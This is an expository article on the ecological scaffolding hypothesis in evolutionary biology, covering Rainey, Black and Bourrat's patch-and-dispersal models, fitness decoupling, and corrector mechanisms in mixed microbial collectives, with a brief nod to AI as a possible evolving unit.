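# Ecological scaffolding: how reproduction imposed from outside becomes internal in evolution, and whether it could in AI

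## Groups that reproduce, and why their origin needs explaining

Ecological scaffolding is a hypothesis in evolutionary biology that groups of organisms first came to reproduce as groups because of the structure of their surroundings. If food lies in separate patches and cells occasionally travel between them, groups of cells will form, die out and give rise to new groups, even though no cell has evolved any means of making a group. Natural selection can then act on the groups, and over many generations it may favor cells that can form and reproduce groups without relying on the patches. The microbiologist Paul Rainey and colleagues proposed the idea under this name in 2017, after experiments on bacteria. Rainey then developed it with Andrew Black, who builds mathematical models, and the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat.

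The same question arises for AI models, because a model can have successors that resemble it, but people and companies do the copying from outside. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argued that if social rules tied such copying to human reproduction, it could cause a person and an AI device to start evolving as a single unit.

### Levels of life and the conditions for selection

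Reproduction happens at several levels in a honeybee colony. The colony produces daughter colonies, which resemble it because they descend from a single queen. The colony contains bees, and the bees contain cells, which divide. The cells contain mitochondria, which supply them with energy and still carry some DNA from their free-living bacterial ancestors. The nucleus contains chromosomes, which consist of genes. Rainey compares this nesting to Matryoshka dolls.

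Biologists who study these levels distinguish particles from collectives. A particle is a lower-level unit that can already reproduce, such as a cell. A collective is a group of particles, whether or not the group itself reproduces.

What helps a particle multiply may harm the collective, as in cancer. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, described another case in the fungus *Aspergillus*, where a mutant hereditary particle outside the nucleus suppresses the normal one. Selection among the particles favors the mutant, which would take over completely if fungi with only the mutant did not die. Selection among the fungi therefore favors the normal type, and the mixture persists.

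Lewontin's paper is best known for its statement of what natural selection requires. He reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behavior.
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations, so that fitness (success in surviving and reproducing) is heritable.

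The population will evolve as long as the three conditions hold. Much of what people associate with Darwin isn't required. Inheritance can work through genes, culture or any other mechanism, and resources need not be scarce. For example, two strains of bacteria might start in equal numbers in more broth than they can use, with one dividing every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After two hours, each original cell of the first strain has become 64 and each of the second has become 16. The faster strain has grown from half the population to four fifths, without either strain taking anything from the other.

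The conditions also do not require individuals in any strict sense. Lewontin applied them to molecules, cells and whole populations. One of his examples is an experiment in which Spiegelman and colleagues put an RNA molecule into a mixture of its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. Some copies contained mistakes. When the mixture also contained a substance that hinders copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. The RNA could not copy itself, so the enzyme copied it, much as a host cell's machinery copies a virus. The molecules still evolved, because the three conditions do not require the copying machinery to belong to the thing it copies.

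Lewontin was more cautious about the evidence. He found it remarkable that biologists so widely accepted selection on units other than the individual organism even though almost no one had observed it directly.

### Transitions, fraternal and egalitarian

Each level in the hierarchy of life had to arise from the one below it. This happens through a transition in individuality, an evolutionary process in which collectives of once independent particles become units of selection themselves. Bourrat (2022), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, cites a count of six types of transition in the history of life. One of these, from single cells to many-celled organisms, took place in at least twenty-five different groups.

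The biologist David Queller divided transitions into two kinds, fraternal and egalitarian, and the review *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* uses the same division. Fraternal transitions unite relatives, such as the cells of an animal's body, which descend from one fertilized egg. Egalitarian transitions unite different lineages, as when one single-celled organism took in another, whose descendants became mitochondria.

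Rainey points out that the two kinds leave different things to explain. The puzzle about a body is how it came to reproduce at all, because its cells are nearly identical and so any offspring will resemble it. The host cell and its bacterium could both reproduce from the start, so the puzzle is how they came to reproduce together, in a way that lets their offspring inherit the partnership.

### The circularity problem

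In the fraternal case, cells at first live singly. Then a mutation makes the daughters of one cell stick together after division, forming a clump. The clump grows as its cells divide, but it has no way of making a second clump, so it is an evolutionary dead end. *Ecological scaffolding*, a page from Rainey's research group at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, compares such a clump to the soma, the part of a body that does not pass into the next generation.

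To have descendants, the clump needs a way to reproduce as a clump. In many-celled organisms this is intricate, because some cells must leave at the right time and grow into a body like the one they left. Biologists usually explain intricate, useful traits by natural selection. But selection among clumps can't explain how clumps began to reproduce, because it works through better reproducers leaving more offspring, which requires clumps that already reproduce.

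The same is true of the other conditions. Clumps must be separate from one another before they can differ, and offspring clumps must resemble their parents. A clump does not have these properties just because its cells do. A biologist can use Lewontin's conditions to predict what will happen to a population that meets them, but not to explain how the population came to meet them. Veit (2021), in *Scaffolding Natural Selection*, credits the philosopher James Griesemer with pressing this point as early as 2000, and thinks most of the literature since then has taken some group-level properties for granted.

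The circularity argument leaves room for selection among groups to improve group reproduction once some crude form of it exists. That crude form may arise through co-option, the reuse of a trait that single cells already had for another purpose. In laboratory populations of "snowflake" yeast, cells fail to separate after division and build branching clusters. Single yeast cells already had a capacity for programmed cell death, which in the clusters helps branches break off and become new clusters. This requires no earlier selection among clusters. Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2019), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, accept this case and a similar one in the volvocine algae, where group formation drew on the cell-cycle controls of a single-celled ancestor. They ask what could happen where no such trait was available. Any explanation of a transition must therefore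 account for the first group reproduction, but co-option is one reasonable answer, so the circularity problem does not prove that transitions need a scaffold.

### Conditions that almost any group can meet

Another difficulty is that the conditions, though hard for an early clump of cells to meet, are very easy for groups that nobody would call a unit.

The standard example comes from the biologist George Williams, who remarked in 1966 that a herd of fleet deer is also a fleet herd of deer. Herds differ in average speed. Faster herds lose fewer animals to predators and leave more offspring. The young inherit their parents' speed, so herds that descend from fast herds are also fast. Herds therefore meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, even though they do nothing as groups to bring this about.

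Suppose every fast deer leaves two fawns and every slow deer leaves one, whatever herd it lives in. A herd of eight fast and two slow deer leaves 18 fawns, and a herd of two fast and eight slow deer leaves 12. The first herd leaves more only because it has more fast deer, though the difference looks like selection between herds. If the twenty deer were regrouped into any other two herds, each deer would leave the same number of fawns and the total would still be 30. Knowing the speed of each deer is enough to work out what happens to the herds. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls such an effect a cross-level by-product, meaning that selection at one level shows up as an apparent effect at another. Bourrat notes that if organisms meet the conditions, arbitrary sets of those organisms typically will too.

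His remedy is to ask what produces the three properties of variation, differences in reproductive success, and inheritance. He distinguishes three grades.

A group's properties are pseudo-Darwinian when they result only from an observer's choice of grouping. Williams's herd is an example if only the observer's decision makes it a herd.

Groups are Darwinian-like when something in their surroundings produces them. Bourrat imagines the deer on a savanna with scattered patches of grass, where each patch has one herd and the grass is the only reason the deer gather. The herds are now real, because the grass determines their boundaries regardless of how an observer would group the deer. A predator attacks now and then, and the faster herds leave more offspring. Even so, a biologist would hesitate to call such a herd an individual, and there would be no herds if the grass spread evenly over the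 plain.

A collective is Darwinian in the full sense when mechanisms inside it produce these properties and give it some resilience when conditions change. On this view, individuality comes in degrees, and a collective that can withstand a wider range of disturbances has more of it. But Clarke (2013), in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, leaves open whether mechanisms in the environment might be enough, at least early in a transition.

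Bourrat's third grade requires both an internal mechanism and resilience, but one can occur without the other. A group of cells might keep a trait it evolved on the patches, such as slow growth, long after the patches have gone. That would be a kind of resilience, but it would not show that the group had acquired its own means of producing offspring groups. Evidence that a trait persists is much easier to find than evidence of an internal mechanism for reproduction.

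### Mats on reeds

The scaffolding hypothesis relies on the middle grade to avoid the circularity. If surroundings alone can give collectives Darwinian-like properties, then selection among collectives can begin before any collective has evolved the means to reproduce. Rainey's favorite illustration is a pond.

The pond holds many kinds of single-celled bacteria that need oxygen. They use up most of the oxygen in the water, so a cell at the surface would grow much better. Some mutants overproduce a sticky substance and can form a mat there, but the mat does not float, so it has to attach to something. Reeds are scattered around the pond. A single cell settles on a reed and divides, and a mat spreads around the stem. Eventually the mat becomes too heavy and collapses. A cell from a surviving mat may then reach the empty reed and start a new mat.

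Each of the properties that selection needs has a source in this scene, and none of the sources is a trait that evolved for the purpose:

| What selection among mats needs | What supplies it |
|---|---|
| Separate mats, which can differ | The spacing of the reeds, too wide for mats to merge |
| Deaths | Collapse under the mat's own weight, which frees a reed |
| Births | The movement of cells from a living mat to a free reed |
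| Inheritance | The single founding cell, whose descendants make up the new mat |

Suppose six reeds each carry a different mat. One mat collapses, and a cell from a neighboring mat takes over its reed, so the neighbor's type now holds two of the six reeds. Cells that divide quickly and build a flimsy mat may do well for some days, but their mat soon sinks. Cells that put resources into the glue divide more slowly, but their mat lasts longer and has more chances to send a founder to the next free reed. Selection therefore acts on two timescales, the doubling time of cells and the much longer doubling time of mats, and selection on the longer timescale can favor cells that selection on the shorter one would eliminate. Black and colleagues turned this reasoning into a mathematical model, with patches of food in place of reeds and dispersal at fixed intervals.

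The pond is a thought experiment that grew out of laboratory work with glass vessels in place of reeds. It shows that the circle can be broken in principle, but not how often it was broken this way in the history of life. One step also needs more explanation, because a cell that is good at sticking to a mat is not obviously good at leaving it. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology page describes simple fragmentation as unlikely to succeed for long. It also raises the possibility that "cheating" cells, which arise inside a mat, could travel and then give rise to mat-formers again.

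Still, the causes are now in the right order. The reeds and the drifting cells first produce a crude kind of reproduction, and selection among mats follows. If a mutation then makes the cells of a mat release founders more reliably, mats with that mutation will spread, and at this point selection among groups helps to explain how groups reproduce. Further changes might replace the reeds. Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Individuality Through Ecology*, give the example of a matrix between cells that holds a group together when nothing outside does. They call the process endogenization; internalization is a plainer word. It is not guaranteed to happen, and until it does, the mats can reproduce only while the reeds are there.

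## Patches and timed dispersal: how surroundings make groups reproduce

Black and colleagues based their model on the pond, replacing the reeds with patches of food. The cells can eat, divide, die and mutate, but have no way to form or reproduce a group.

Each round of the model goes as follows:

1. One cell lands in each patch. All patches hold the same amount of food.
2. The cell and its descendants divide until food runs short. Deaths then outnumber divisions, and the population shrinks.
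3. After a fixed time T, something outside the cells, such as wind, splashing water or a tide, carries a few of them to a fresh set of patches. The rest die.
4. Each new patch again gets one founder. The draw works as if someone had pooled all the living cells and picked one at random for each patch, so a patch with twice as many living cells founds twice as many new patches on average.

### Growth and decline in one patch

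Suppose a patch starts with a million units of food, and each new cell uses up one unit. Let y be the food that remains and x the number of living cells, both as fractions of that million. Time runs in average cell lifetimes. The growth rate β (beta) is the number of times a cell would divide in an average lifetime if food stayed at its starting level. Two equations then describe the patch:

dy/dt = −βxy

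dx/dt = (βy − 1)x

In the first equation, food disappears faster when there are more cells, when more food is left, and when the cells grow faster. In the second, each cell divides at rate βy, where y is the remaining food, and dies at rate 1. At the start y is 1, so the population grows only if β is above 1. It stops growing when y has fallen to 1/β, because cells then die as fast as they divide.

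The size of the population at its peak follows from these equations. Dividing the second by the first removes time:

dx/dy = −1 + 1/(βy)

The patch starts with almost no cells and all its food, so x is close to 0 when y is 1. Integrating from there gives x = 1 − y + (ln y)/β. Putting in y = 1/β gives the peak:

1 − 1/β − (ln β)/β

This is about 0.118, or 118,000 cells, for a fast grower with β = 1.8, and about 45,000 cells for a slow grower with β = 1.4. The fast grower reaches a higher peak because it turns more of the food into cells before deaths overtake divisions, and a smaller share of those cells has died by then. But it peaks after about 16.5 lifetimes, while the slow grower peaks after about 31, when the fast population has already used up its food and collapsed.

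### Early and late dispersal

The better growth rate therefore depends on when dispersal comes. The equations give these numbers of living cells in a patch with a single founder:

| Founder | Dispersal at T = 10 | Dispersal at T = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast grower (β = 1.8) | 2,900 | 350 |
| Slow grower (β = 1.4) | 55 | 45,000 |

Suppose one of 64 patches has a slow founder and the other 63 have fast ones. If dispersal comes at time 30, the slow patch holds about two thirds of all living cells, and its cells will found about 43 of the next 64 patches. If dispersal comes at time 10, its cells have about a one in fifty chance of founding any.

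The slow grower's success at T = 30 depends on having a patch to itself. When both types share a patch, the ratio of fast to slow cells grows at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates times y. This rate is positive while any food is left, so the slow type's share falls in every shared patch, whatever the dispersal time. If one fast and one slow cell founded a patch together, the fast cell would have about 350 living descendants at time 30 and the slow cell would usually have none.

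The patches differ from Williams's herds of deer because the grouping itself affects which cells succeed. The slow cell has 45,000 descendants when it is alone and usually none when it has a fast neighbor, whereas each deer leaves the same number of fawns however an observer regroups the herds.

### What evolved in the simulations

Black and colleagues then let growth rates mutate in small steps. All cells started at 1.8, and no cell could exceed 2, because chemistry and physics limit how fast a real cell can divide. They did 50 runs with dispersal at time 10 and 50 with dispersal at time 30, each lasting 200 generations of patches.

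Growth rates climbed to the limit of 2 when dispersal was early and fell when it was late. In both cases, the number of cells per patch at dispersal rose and then leveled off. The level reached under late dispersal fits the equations, in which a growth rate slightly over 1.4 leaves the most cells at T = 30 because at that rate the population peaks just before dispersal.

The fall took longer than the rise because a slower mutant starts as a rare cell among faster relatives, and its share of the patch shrinks as long as it stays there. It can spread only if it happens to found a new patch at dispersal. There it has no competitors, and the patch does well.

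Black and colleagues attribute the result to the timing of dispersal. The slow growers could be called cooperators, since they hold back while food is plentiful, and the fast mutants cheats, but Black and colleagues think these labels are unnecessary and distract from the timing. Their model doesn't assume that cells cooperate at the outset.

They also caution that a patch in this model is not an organism, even a very simple one. Changes in the cells' growth rate fully explain why later patches do better, and no trait has evolved that makes sense only for a patch.

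### Sterile helpers

Most cells in an animal's body never contribute to the next generation of animals. To see whether patches could favor such a division of labor, Black and colleagues added a second type of cell. Each time an ordinary cell divides, it has a probability q of producing a helper instead of another ordinary cell. Helpers eat, but they can't divide or found a patch. Both q and β can mutate.

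Without any compensating benefit, helpers are a waste of food, and q fell to zero under early and late dispersal alike. The modelers then gave helpers a use. If z is the number of helpers, as a fraction of the initial food like x, a patch's chance of supplying a founder is proportional to

(1 + 200z)x

With a million units of food, 5,000 helpers would double the patch's chances. Black and colleagues suggest that helpers might improve its chances by attracting whatever carries the cells.

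With this bonus and dispersal at 30, q rose until about 8% of divisions produced a helper. The exact percentage depends on the assumed size of the bonus. With dispersal at 10, helpers were not favored.

Compound growth explains the difference. Suppose ordinary cells have a growth rate of 2 and 1% of their divisions produce helpers. After ten lifetimes there are about 18% fewer ordinary cells than if no helpers were made, because each early helper replaces a whole line of descendants. The helpers raise the patch's chances by only about 3%. Under late dispersal, food limits the population more than time does. Making helpers slows the increase of ordinary cells and postpones the crash, so the cells can divide faster without crashing too early. Their growth rate therefore settled higher than it had without useful helpers.

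The growth rate limit of 2 also matters here. At a rate of about 2.4, the cell population would already peak at T = 10. With still faster growth, it would crash before dispersal, and helpers could then be favored under early dispersal too. Black and colleagues think this is unlikely in real cells, which probably already grow at close to their maximum rate. Mutations that slow growth arise much more easily.

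The modelers wrote the benefit into the formula, so the result can't explain how a cell acquires the ability to help, but it shows that selection among patches can maintain a costly, sterile cell type once that type aids dispersal. Black and colleagues see this as arguably an early step in internalization, because selection on patches now sets q, a rudimentary program of development. But the cells still need wind or tide to carry them and patches to keep them apart. Helpers that supplied a new site with food, as the seed leaves of some plants feed a seedling, could free the groups from the patches, a much larger step that Black and colleagues mention only as a possibility.

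### Hosts as patches

A patch can also be a living body. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* includes organisms that host symbionts among the possible kinds of patch. For a pathogen, each host is a separate supply of resources, and transmission to another host is dispersal.

The same tension between timescales appears in earlier models of virulence. A strain that multiplies quickly will outgrow a milder strain in the same host, but if it kills the host before transmission, it disappears along with its competitors. Late transmission therefore favors slower growth, as late dispersal does in the patches.

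Black and colleagues use the helper model to predict that pathogens with very few founders per infection, such as HIV, may have evolved divisions of labor that biologists have not yet recognized. They cite *Salmonella typhimurium* as a likely case. Some of its cells provoke inflammation in the gut, which benefits a faster-growing type, but the host's defenses kill the cells that provoked it. Like the model's sterile helpers, these cells benefit others and leave no descendants.

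The comparison between pathogens in hosts and cells in patches has limits. *The effect of bottleneck size on evolution in nested Darwinian populations* (Nitschke, Black and colleagues, 2023) notes that pathogens often transmit before their numbers peak. Transmission is also under selection, since a pathogen can evolve to make its host cough, whereas the wind in the patch model does not change in response to the cells.

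### Fitness decoupling

In the late-dispersal simulations, patches do better and better while cells grow more and more slowly. Biologists call this pattern "fitness decoupling". On the usual account, a group's fitness at first simply reflects the fitness of its cells. As a transition proceeds, the group's fitness rises and the cells' fitness falls, as though the cells had transferred some of their fitness to the group.

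Black and colleagues explain that growth rate and the number of new patches can move in opposite directions because growth rate measures a cell's success over a few divisions, while the number of new patches measures success over a whole round.

Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, went further and proved that the two fitnesses cannot come apart when a biologist measures them over the same events. They distinguish three ways to measure the fitness of a cell:

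- Count only what happens inside one group, and ignore the births and deaths of groups. This is suitable for asking which cell line will take over a body, as in cancer.
- Estimate how well the cell would do alone, if it could not form groups. This may say something about the group's single-celled ancestor.
- Count all the cell's descendants across the births and deaths of groups.

Only the third covers the same events as group fitness, and the two always agree. Their proof sorts groups by size and follows the number in each size class. Once the proportions of the classes have settled, every class grows by the same factor at each step, and so does the total number of cells. For example, 50 groups of one cell, 30 of two and 20 of four make 100 groups and 190 cells. If every class grows by 10%, both totals also grow by 10%, to 110 groups and 209 cells. The proof requires the proportions to settle.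 They might not if groups could grow or shrink without limit, but that is not realistic for these transitions.

The slow patch among 63 fast ones leaves about 43 patches, and its founding cell leaves about 43 founding cells. The cell has sacrificed nothing over that span, though it would seem to have done so if one stopped counting before dispersal.

In the late-dispersal simulations, cell growth falls while group success rises, even though the patches have no means of reproducing themselves. Seeing the same combination in an experiment is therefore not enough to show that individuality has moved up a level.

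Bourrat and colleagues propose looking at traits and the tradeoffs between them instead. On their account, a group often starts out under the same tradeoff as its single-celled ancestors, and gains in one trait by giving up some of another. Later, a rarer mutation lets it improve both, which they call tradeoff breaking.

In cyanobacteria, for example, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which disables the enzyme the bacteria need to turn nitrogen gas into a usable form. Some single-celled species get around this by photosynthesizing during the day and fixing nitrogen at night. *Anabaena*, which grows as a chain of cells, can do both at once because some of its cells specialize in fixing nitrogen and exchange it for carbon compounds the others make.

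Bourrat and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworked the model with helpers. They assumed that mutations usually change growth rate much more than helper production, and that helpers eat nothing. At first, growth rate fell while patches became more successful. As helpers became more common, growth rate recovered and the patches continued to improve.

Tradeoff breaking is a better marker of a transition than a drop in cell growth, because it shows that groups can do something single cells could not. But Bourrat and colleagues acknowledge that it also happens outside transitions, so it needs to be considered alongside evidence that groups form and persist. Tradeoffs can also break while reproduction is still imposed from outside, as in the patch model, where dispersal depends entirely on the surroundings.

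### More than one founder

The simulations depend on three strict conditions: each patch starts with a single founder, nothing moves between patches while the populations grow, and dispersal happens in all patches at the same time. In nature, all three conditions will often fail to hold.

Nitschke and colleagues tested the first condition with a new model in which waste builds up and kills cells, concentrating on late dispersal. With one founder per patch, the average growth rate fell from 3 to about 1.5. With two to five founders, it fell more slowly. In simulations with 100 patches, the population still reached an equilibrium with 15 founders, but with 20 the growth rate rose indefinitely.

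When a patch has more founders, fast and slow cells compete from the first day rather than only after a mutation, which strengthens selection within the patch. Selection among patches also weakens, because a patch's size depends less on any one founder's growth rate. In the 100-patch simulations, the two forces nearly balanced at about 15 founders.

That threshold depends on the number of patches. With 500 patches, chance played a smaller part in dispersal, and selection among patches remained strong enough at every founder number tested, up to 20.

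In one set of simulations, growth rates fell even when only about five patches in 100 went through a bottleneck of a single founder and the rest had 20 founders. If a single founder happens to be a slow cell, its patch will consist almost entirely of slow cells. Twenty cells from that patch will then probably all be slow, so the benefit of one bottleneck lasts through several later rounds without one.

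This makes the scaffold more plausible in nature, because it doesn't need a perfect bottleneck every time. It also leaves unexplained why single-cell bottlenecks are so common among living things. Nitschke and colleagues suggest that bottleneck size may itself evolve. When they gave cells a heritable "stickiness" that affected how many traveled together, the stickiness evolved to some extent, but they couldn't establish why.

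### Mixing between groups

In Nitschke's model, all the founders of a patch come from the same parent patch. This is probably an important reason the process still works with several founders.

Suppose instead that the founders come from a common pool in which half the cells are slow. If each patch has one founder, half the patches will be entirely slow and half entirely fast, which gives selection the largest possible difference to act on. If each has 20, about three quarters of the patches will start with between 8 and 12 slow cells, so the patches will be much alike, and fast cells will outgrow slow ones in nearly all of them. Pooling does no harm in the original model only because each patch has a single founder.

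Movement during growth should be harmful for a similar reason. A fast cell that drifts into a slow patch early on has plenty of food and slower competitors. Nitschke and colleagues left such migration out and say that its effects need more work.

Some kinds of scaffold can still work despite mixing. In *The role of the ecological scaffold*, Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023) simulated microbes that improve conditions for everyone in their group but take up food 2% more slowly than their selfish relatives. When food was fairly plentiful, a single such mutant had a 0.004% chance of taking over its group. When food was very scarce, the chance was 4.4%, close to the 5.8% for a mutant with no disadvantage. Scarcity keeps groups small, and in small groups luck can outweigh a modest disadvantage. The helpful type could then also spread from group to group by luck, even though dispersal mixed cells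 at random.

Patches and dispersal can help a costly trait spread without selection among groups. Finding such a trait in a patchy environment is therefore not enough to show that selection among groups produced it.

### Dispersal out of step

Dispersal also has to come late for nearly every patch. If a fast-growing patch dispersed at time 16.5, it would have about 118,000 living cells, more than twice as many as a slow patch has at time 30. Irregular timing therefore gives fast growers occasional large successes. It also makes patches resemble their parents less, because a patch's size depends partly on when dispersal occurs.

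Black and colleagues report that scaffolding tolerates some variation in when patches disperse. When they varied how long patches had to grow, slower growth still evolved, but the slowdown was smaller. The timing therefore doesn't have to be perfectly regular, as long as most patches run short of food before their cells leave.

### Removing the patches

Removing the patches has a more drastic effect than any of these changes. Black and colleagues say the Darwinian-like properties would vanish instantly, just as the herds on the savanna would if the grass spread evenly. This would happen even after 200 generations of selection among patches, because the cells would not have evolved a way to separate into groups or to found new ones.

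The cells would still be there, and at first they would still grow slowly. But in a single well-mixed population, any faster-growing mutant would have the same advantage it has inside a shared patch, and no dispersal event would reverse it. Slow growth would then be lost too, unless something else had changed to protect it. *The role of the ecological scaffold* similarly notes that a sharp increase in food would let selfish mutants displace Jones's helpful microbes.

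## How a mixed group comes to resemble its parent group

In the patch model, new patches resembled their parent patches because a single cell founded each one. This doesn't work for a collective that needs two kinds of cell, because one founder can supply only one kind. Both kinds have to reach each offspring collective in roughly the right proportions. Egalitarian transitions, such as the one that produced mitochondria, had to solve this problem.

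### Chance and unequal growth

Suppose half the cells in a parent collective are red and half are blue, and each offspring starts with n cells drawn at random. The offspring will be half red on average, but individual ones will vary. If p is the red share in the parent, the standard deviation of the red share among the offspring is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If half the parent group's cells are red, the standard deviation of the red share among an offspring group's founders is about 13 percentage points with 15 founders and 5 points with 100. With 15 founders, 39% of offspring groups start with seven cells of one color and eight of the other, the most even split possible, and about one in eight starts with at least 11 cells of one color. With 100 founders, about 96% start with between 40 and 60 red cells.

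Larger samples reduce this chance error, but they don't correct the bias toward whichever color grows faster. Let the growth rates of red and blue cells be r₁ and r₂. If nothing limits growth, a growth period of length T multiplies the ratio of red to blue by e^((r₁ − r₂)T). If r₁ − r₂ is 2 and T is 1, the ratio increases by a factor of 7.4. A collective that starts half red ends up 88% red, and its average offspring ends up 98% red.

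### The stochastic corrector

The same problem arises in research on the origin of life. An early cell would have needed several kinds of self-copying molecule, and the kind that copied fastest would have crowded out the others. *Group selection of early replicators and the origin of life* (Szathmáry and Demeter, 1987) proposed a solution now known as the stochastic corrector model.

The review *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* describes a model in which each compartment holds a small number of molecules of two kinds, which multiply independently and compete for the same building blocks. Both kinds contribute to a shared metabolism, so a compartment with a good mix grows faster, and one that lacks either kind can't reproduce. When a compartment is full, it splits in two, and each molecule goes to one half at random.

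Suppose the best mix is four fast-copying and four slow-copying molecules, and a compartment that starts with this mix has ten fast and six slow by the time it splits into two halves of eight. In about 49% of such splits, one half gets four of each again, while the other gets six fast and two slow. Random division spoils the mix in many compartments but restores it in some, and selection favors those because they grow faster. In the model, this works only if each compartment holds few molecules. With a hundred times as many in the same proportions, a split would practically never restore the even mix.

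The review reports that, under more realistic assumptions, about 100 different genes could have survived together in a simple early cell. According to *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection*, the first experimental illustration came in 2016, from replicating molecules in temporary compartments.

Stochastic correction keeps both kinds in the population without making any compartment better at producing offspring like itself. Selection has to remove the failures in every generation, and sometimes it can't remove them fast enough. *The success of artificial selection for collective composition* (Lee, Shou and Park, 2025) modeled groups containing two kinds of cells, one of which grew 6% faster than the other. Neither kind affected the other's growth. In each round, the best of ten groups founded all ten groups of the next round, with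 1,000 cells each.

When the target was 50% fast cells, selection failed from every starting share, and the groups settled at about 70%. By the paper's formulas, leaving out mutation, growth from an even mix raises the share of fast cells by nearly 4 percentage points, and picking the best of ten groups lowers it by slightly less than 3, so the share still rises. Selection could reach a target of 90% from any starting share, but a target of 10% only from a low one. A growth advantage changes the proportions most when both kinds are common, so intermediate mixes are the hardest to maintain.

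Lee and colleagues found that selection could reach any target when groups had about 700 founders or fewer. Smaller samples differ more from one another, so selection has more variation to act on. Less accurate copying of the parent group can therefore make selection more effective under stochastic correction.

### Correction during growth

In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (2020), Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues asked whether cells could evolve to restore the right mix themselves. They imagined a device that keeps bacteria in thousands of tiny droplets, measures each droplet's color, and dilutes and splits the selected droplets. In their simulations, 1,000 collectives each started with 15 red and blue cells. After a period of growth, the 20% of collectives whose color was furthest from an even purple died out. Each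 survivor left one offspring, and randomly chosen survivors left extra offspring to replace the collectives that had died out. Cells never moved between collectives.

Red cells started with a growth rate of 6 and blue cells with 4. Mutations could change these rates and how strongly cells of one color held back the other. When the modelers removed collectives at random instead, the purple collectives disappeared in fewer than ten generations and only red ones remained.

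When the modelers selected for purple, most collectives were still far too red for the first few tens of generations. Both colors survived because a few collectives were less red by chance, as in the stochastic corrector. Then the average color began to move back toward purple. From about generation 1,000 the collectives also became more alike, and by generation 7,000 the average had reached the target.

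Growth rates rose during this time, so collectives became crowded before the growth period ended. Once they were crowded, their final color depended less on who grew fastest and more on how cells competed. If R and B are the numbers of red and blue cells, in units of 1,500, the equations for growth within a collective are

dR/dt = r₁R(1 − 0.8R − bB)

dB/dt = r₂B(1 − 0.3B − cR)

Here b is how strongly blue cells hold back red ones, and c is how strongly red cells hold back blue ones. The other two numbers could not evolve. They set how many cells each color can sustain alone, 1,875 for red and 5,000 for blue.

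Both b and c started at 0.15. At those values, a collective that had time to settle would have been only 19% red, so faster growth alone would have overshot the target. Over the generations, b fell to nearly zero. If b is zero, c has to be 0.5 for an even mix. Red cells then level off at 1,875 however many blue cells there are, and they limit the blue cells to the same number. A collective founded by 12 red and three blue cells still ends up close to purple, because the red cells reach their limit and the blue cells catch up.

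Doulcier and colleagues call this mechanism the developmental corrector. In 60 further runs with 100 collectives each, the average color always ended within a few percentage points of the target, and no population lost either color. Populations also reached targets other than an even mix, although extreme ones took longer.

The mechanism needs cells that can affect one another. When the modelers switched off competition and let only growth rates evolve, the two rates became equal. This removed the bias toward red but didn't correct chance errors, so the collectives still depended on selection in every generation. Small founding samples help the stochastic corrector, but very small ones can hinder developmental correction because the collectives don't become crowded in time. Short growth periods can hinder it for the same reason.

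### The map from founding mix to final mix

A function G summarizes what happens during one growth period. If x is the red share among the founders, G(x) is the red share at the end. When growth has no limit,

G(x) = 1/(1 + (1/x − 1)e^(−(r₁ − r₂)T))

A fixed point is a share that growth leaves unchanged, so that G(x) = x. All blue and all red are always fixed points, because a missing color can't return. If red grows faster, the formula has no other fixed points, and every mixed collective moves toward all red. After evolution under competition, G has another fixed point at one half, and mixed collectives move toward it from both sides.

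The slope of G at the fixed point determines how much of a founding error remains after growth. With a slope of 0.5, a collective that starts 10 points too red ends up 5 points too red. In the table, G is a straight line through one half, with 15 founders per collective and no selection by color. The last column gives the standard deviation of final color once errors from successive generations have built up.

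| Slope at the fixed point | Final red share if 80% of founders are red | Lasting spread among collectives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Grows until one color is lost |
| 0.5 | 65% | About 7 points |
| 0.1 | 53% | About 1 point |

With a slope of 1, each collective keeps the mix it starts with, including any sampling error, and passes it on. With a slope near zero, a collective that is unusually red by chance has purple offspring. The offspring do inherit the cells' competitive traits, which determine the fixed point. If the cells of one lineage settle at 50% red and those of another at 60%, that difference will persist from parent to offspring, and selection among collectives can act on it.

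Wenying Shou, who reviewed the paper and later worked on the model of fast and slow cells, objected that "developmental correction" is a biologist's term for a steady ratio between species. Doulcier and colleagues replied that G describes the path from a collective's birth to its adult state, which may end before the populations settle. That distinction is fair in general, but less so for the evolved collectives, whose cells grow fast enough to come close to their steady ratio. The mechanism is largely ordinary coexistence between competitors, but the model also shows that selection among collectives can move the steady ratio to a particular value and make collectives return to it faster.

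### When selection by color stops

To see whether the result would last, Doulcier and colleagues stopped selecting by color and removed collectives at random. Collectives with the original cell traits lost one color within ten generations. Those with the evolved traits stayed close to purple as long as no new mutations occurred. When mutations were allowed, these collectives still produced purple offspring for more than 200 generations before changes in the cells' traits eroded the correction.

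The evolved cells therefore restore their collective's composition, which previously required selection by color. Only that selection had stopped. The droplets still kept the collectives apart, and the device still sampled each one and gave the sample a fresh place to grow. Rainey goes too far in describing the result as resemblance that lasts even after the scaffold is removed, because the collectives had acquired no way to reproduce on their own.

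### Red and green bacteria in wells

Rainey reports that Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell carried out a laboratory version of the thought experiment with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The two strains differed only in whether they made a red or a green fluorescent protein, so an even mixture looked yellow. They filled 60 wells of a plate with equal numbers of each strain. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and put each sample into a fresh well. The other 30 communities died out.

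In one treatment they chose the communities closest to yellow, and in the other they chose at random. After 35 cycles (70 days), green had taken over every community in the random treatment, because green cells grew faster. Under selection for yellow, both colors were still present.

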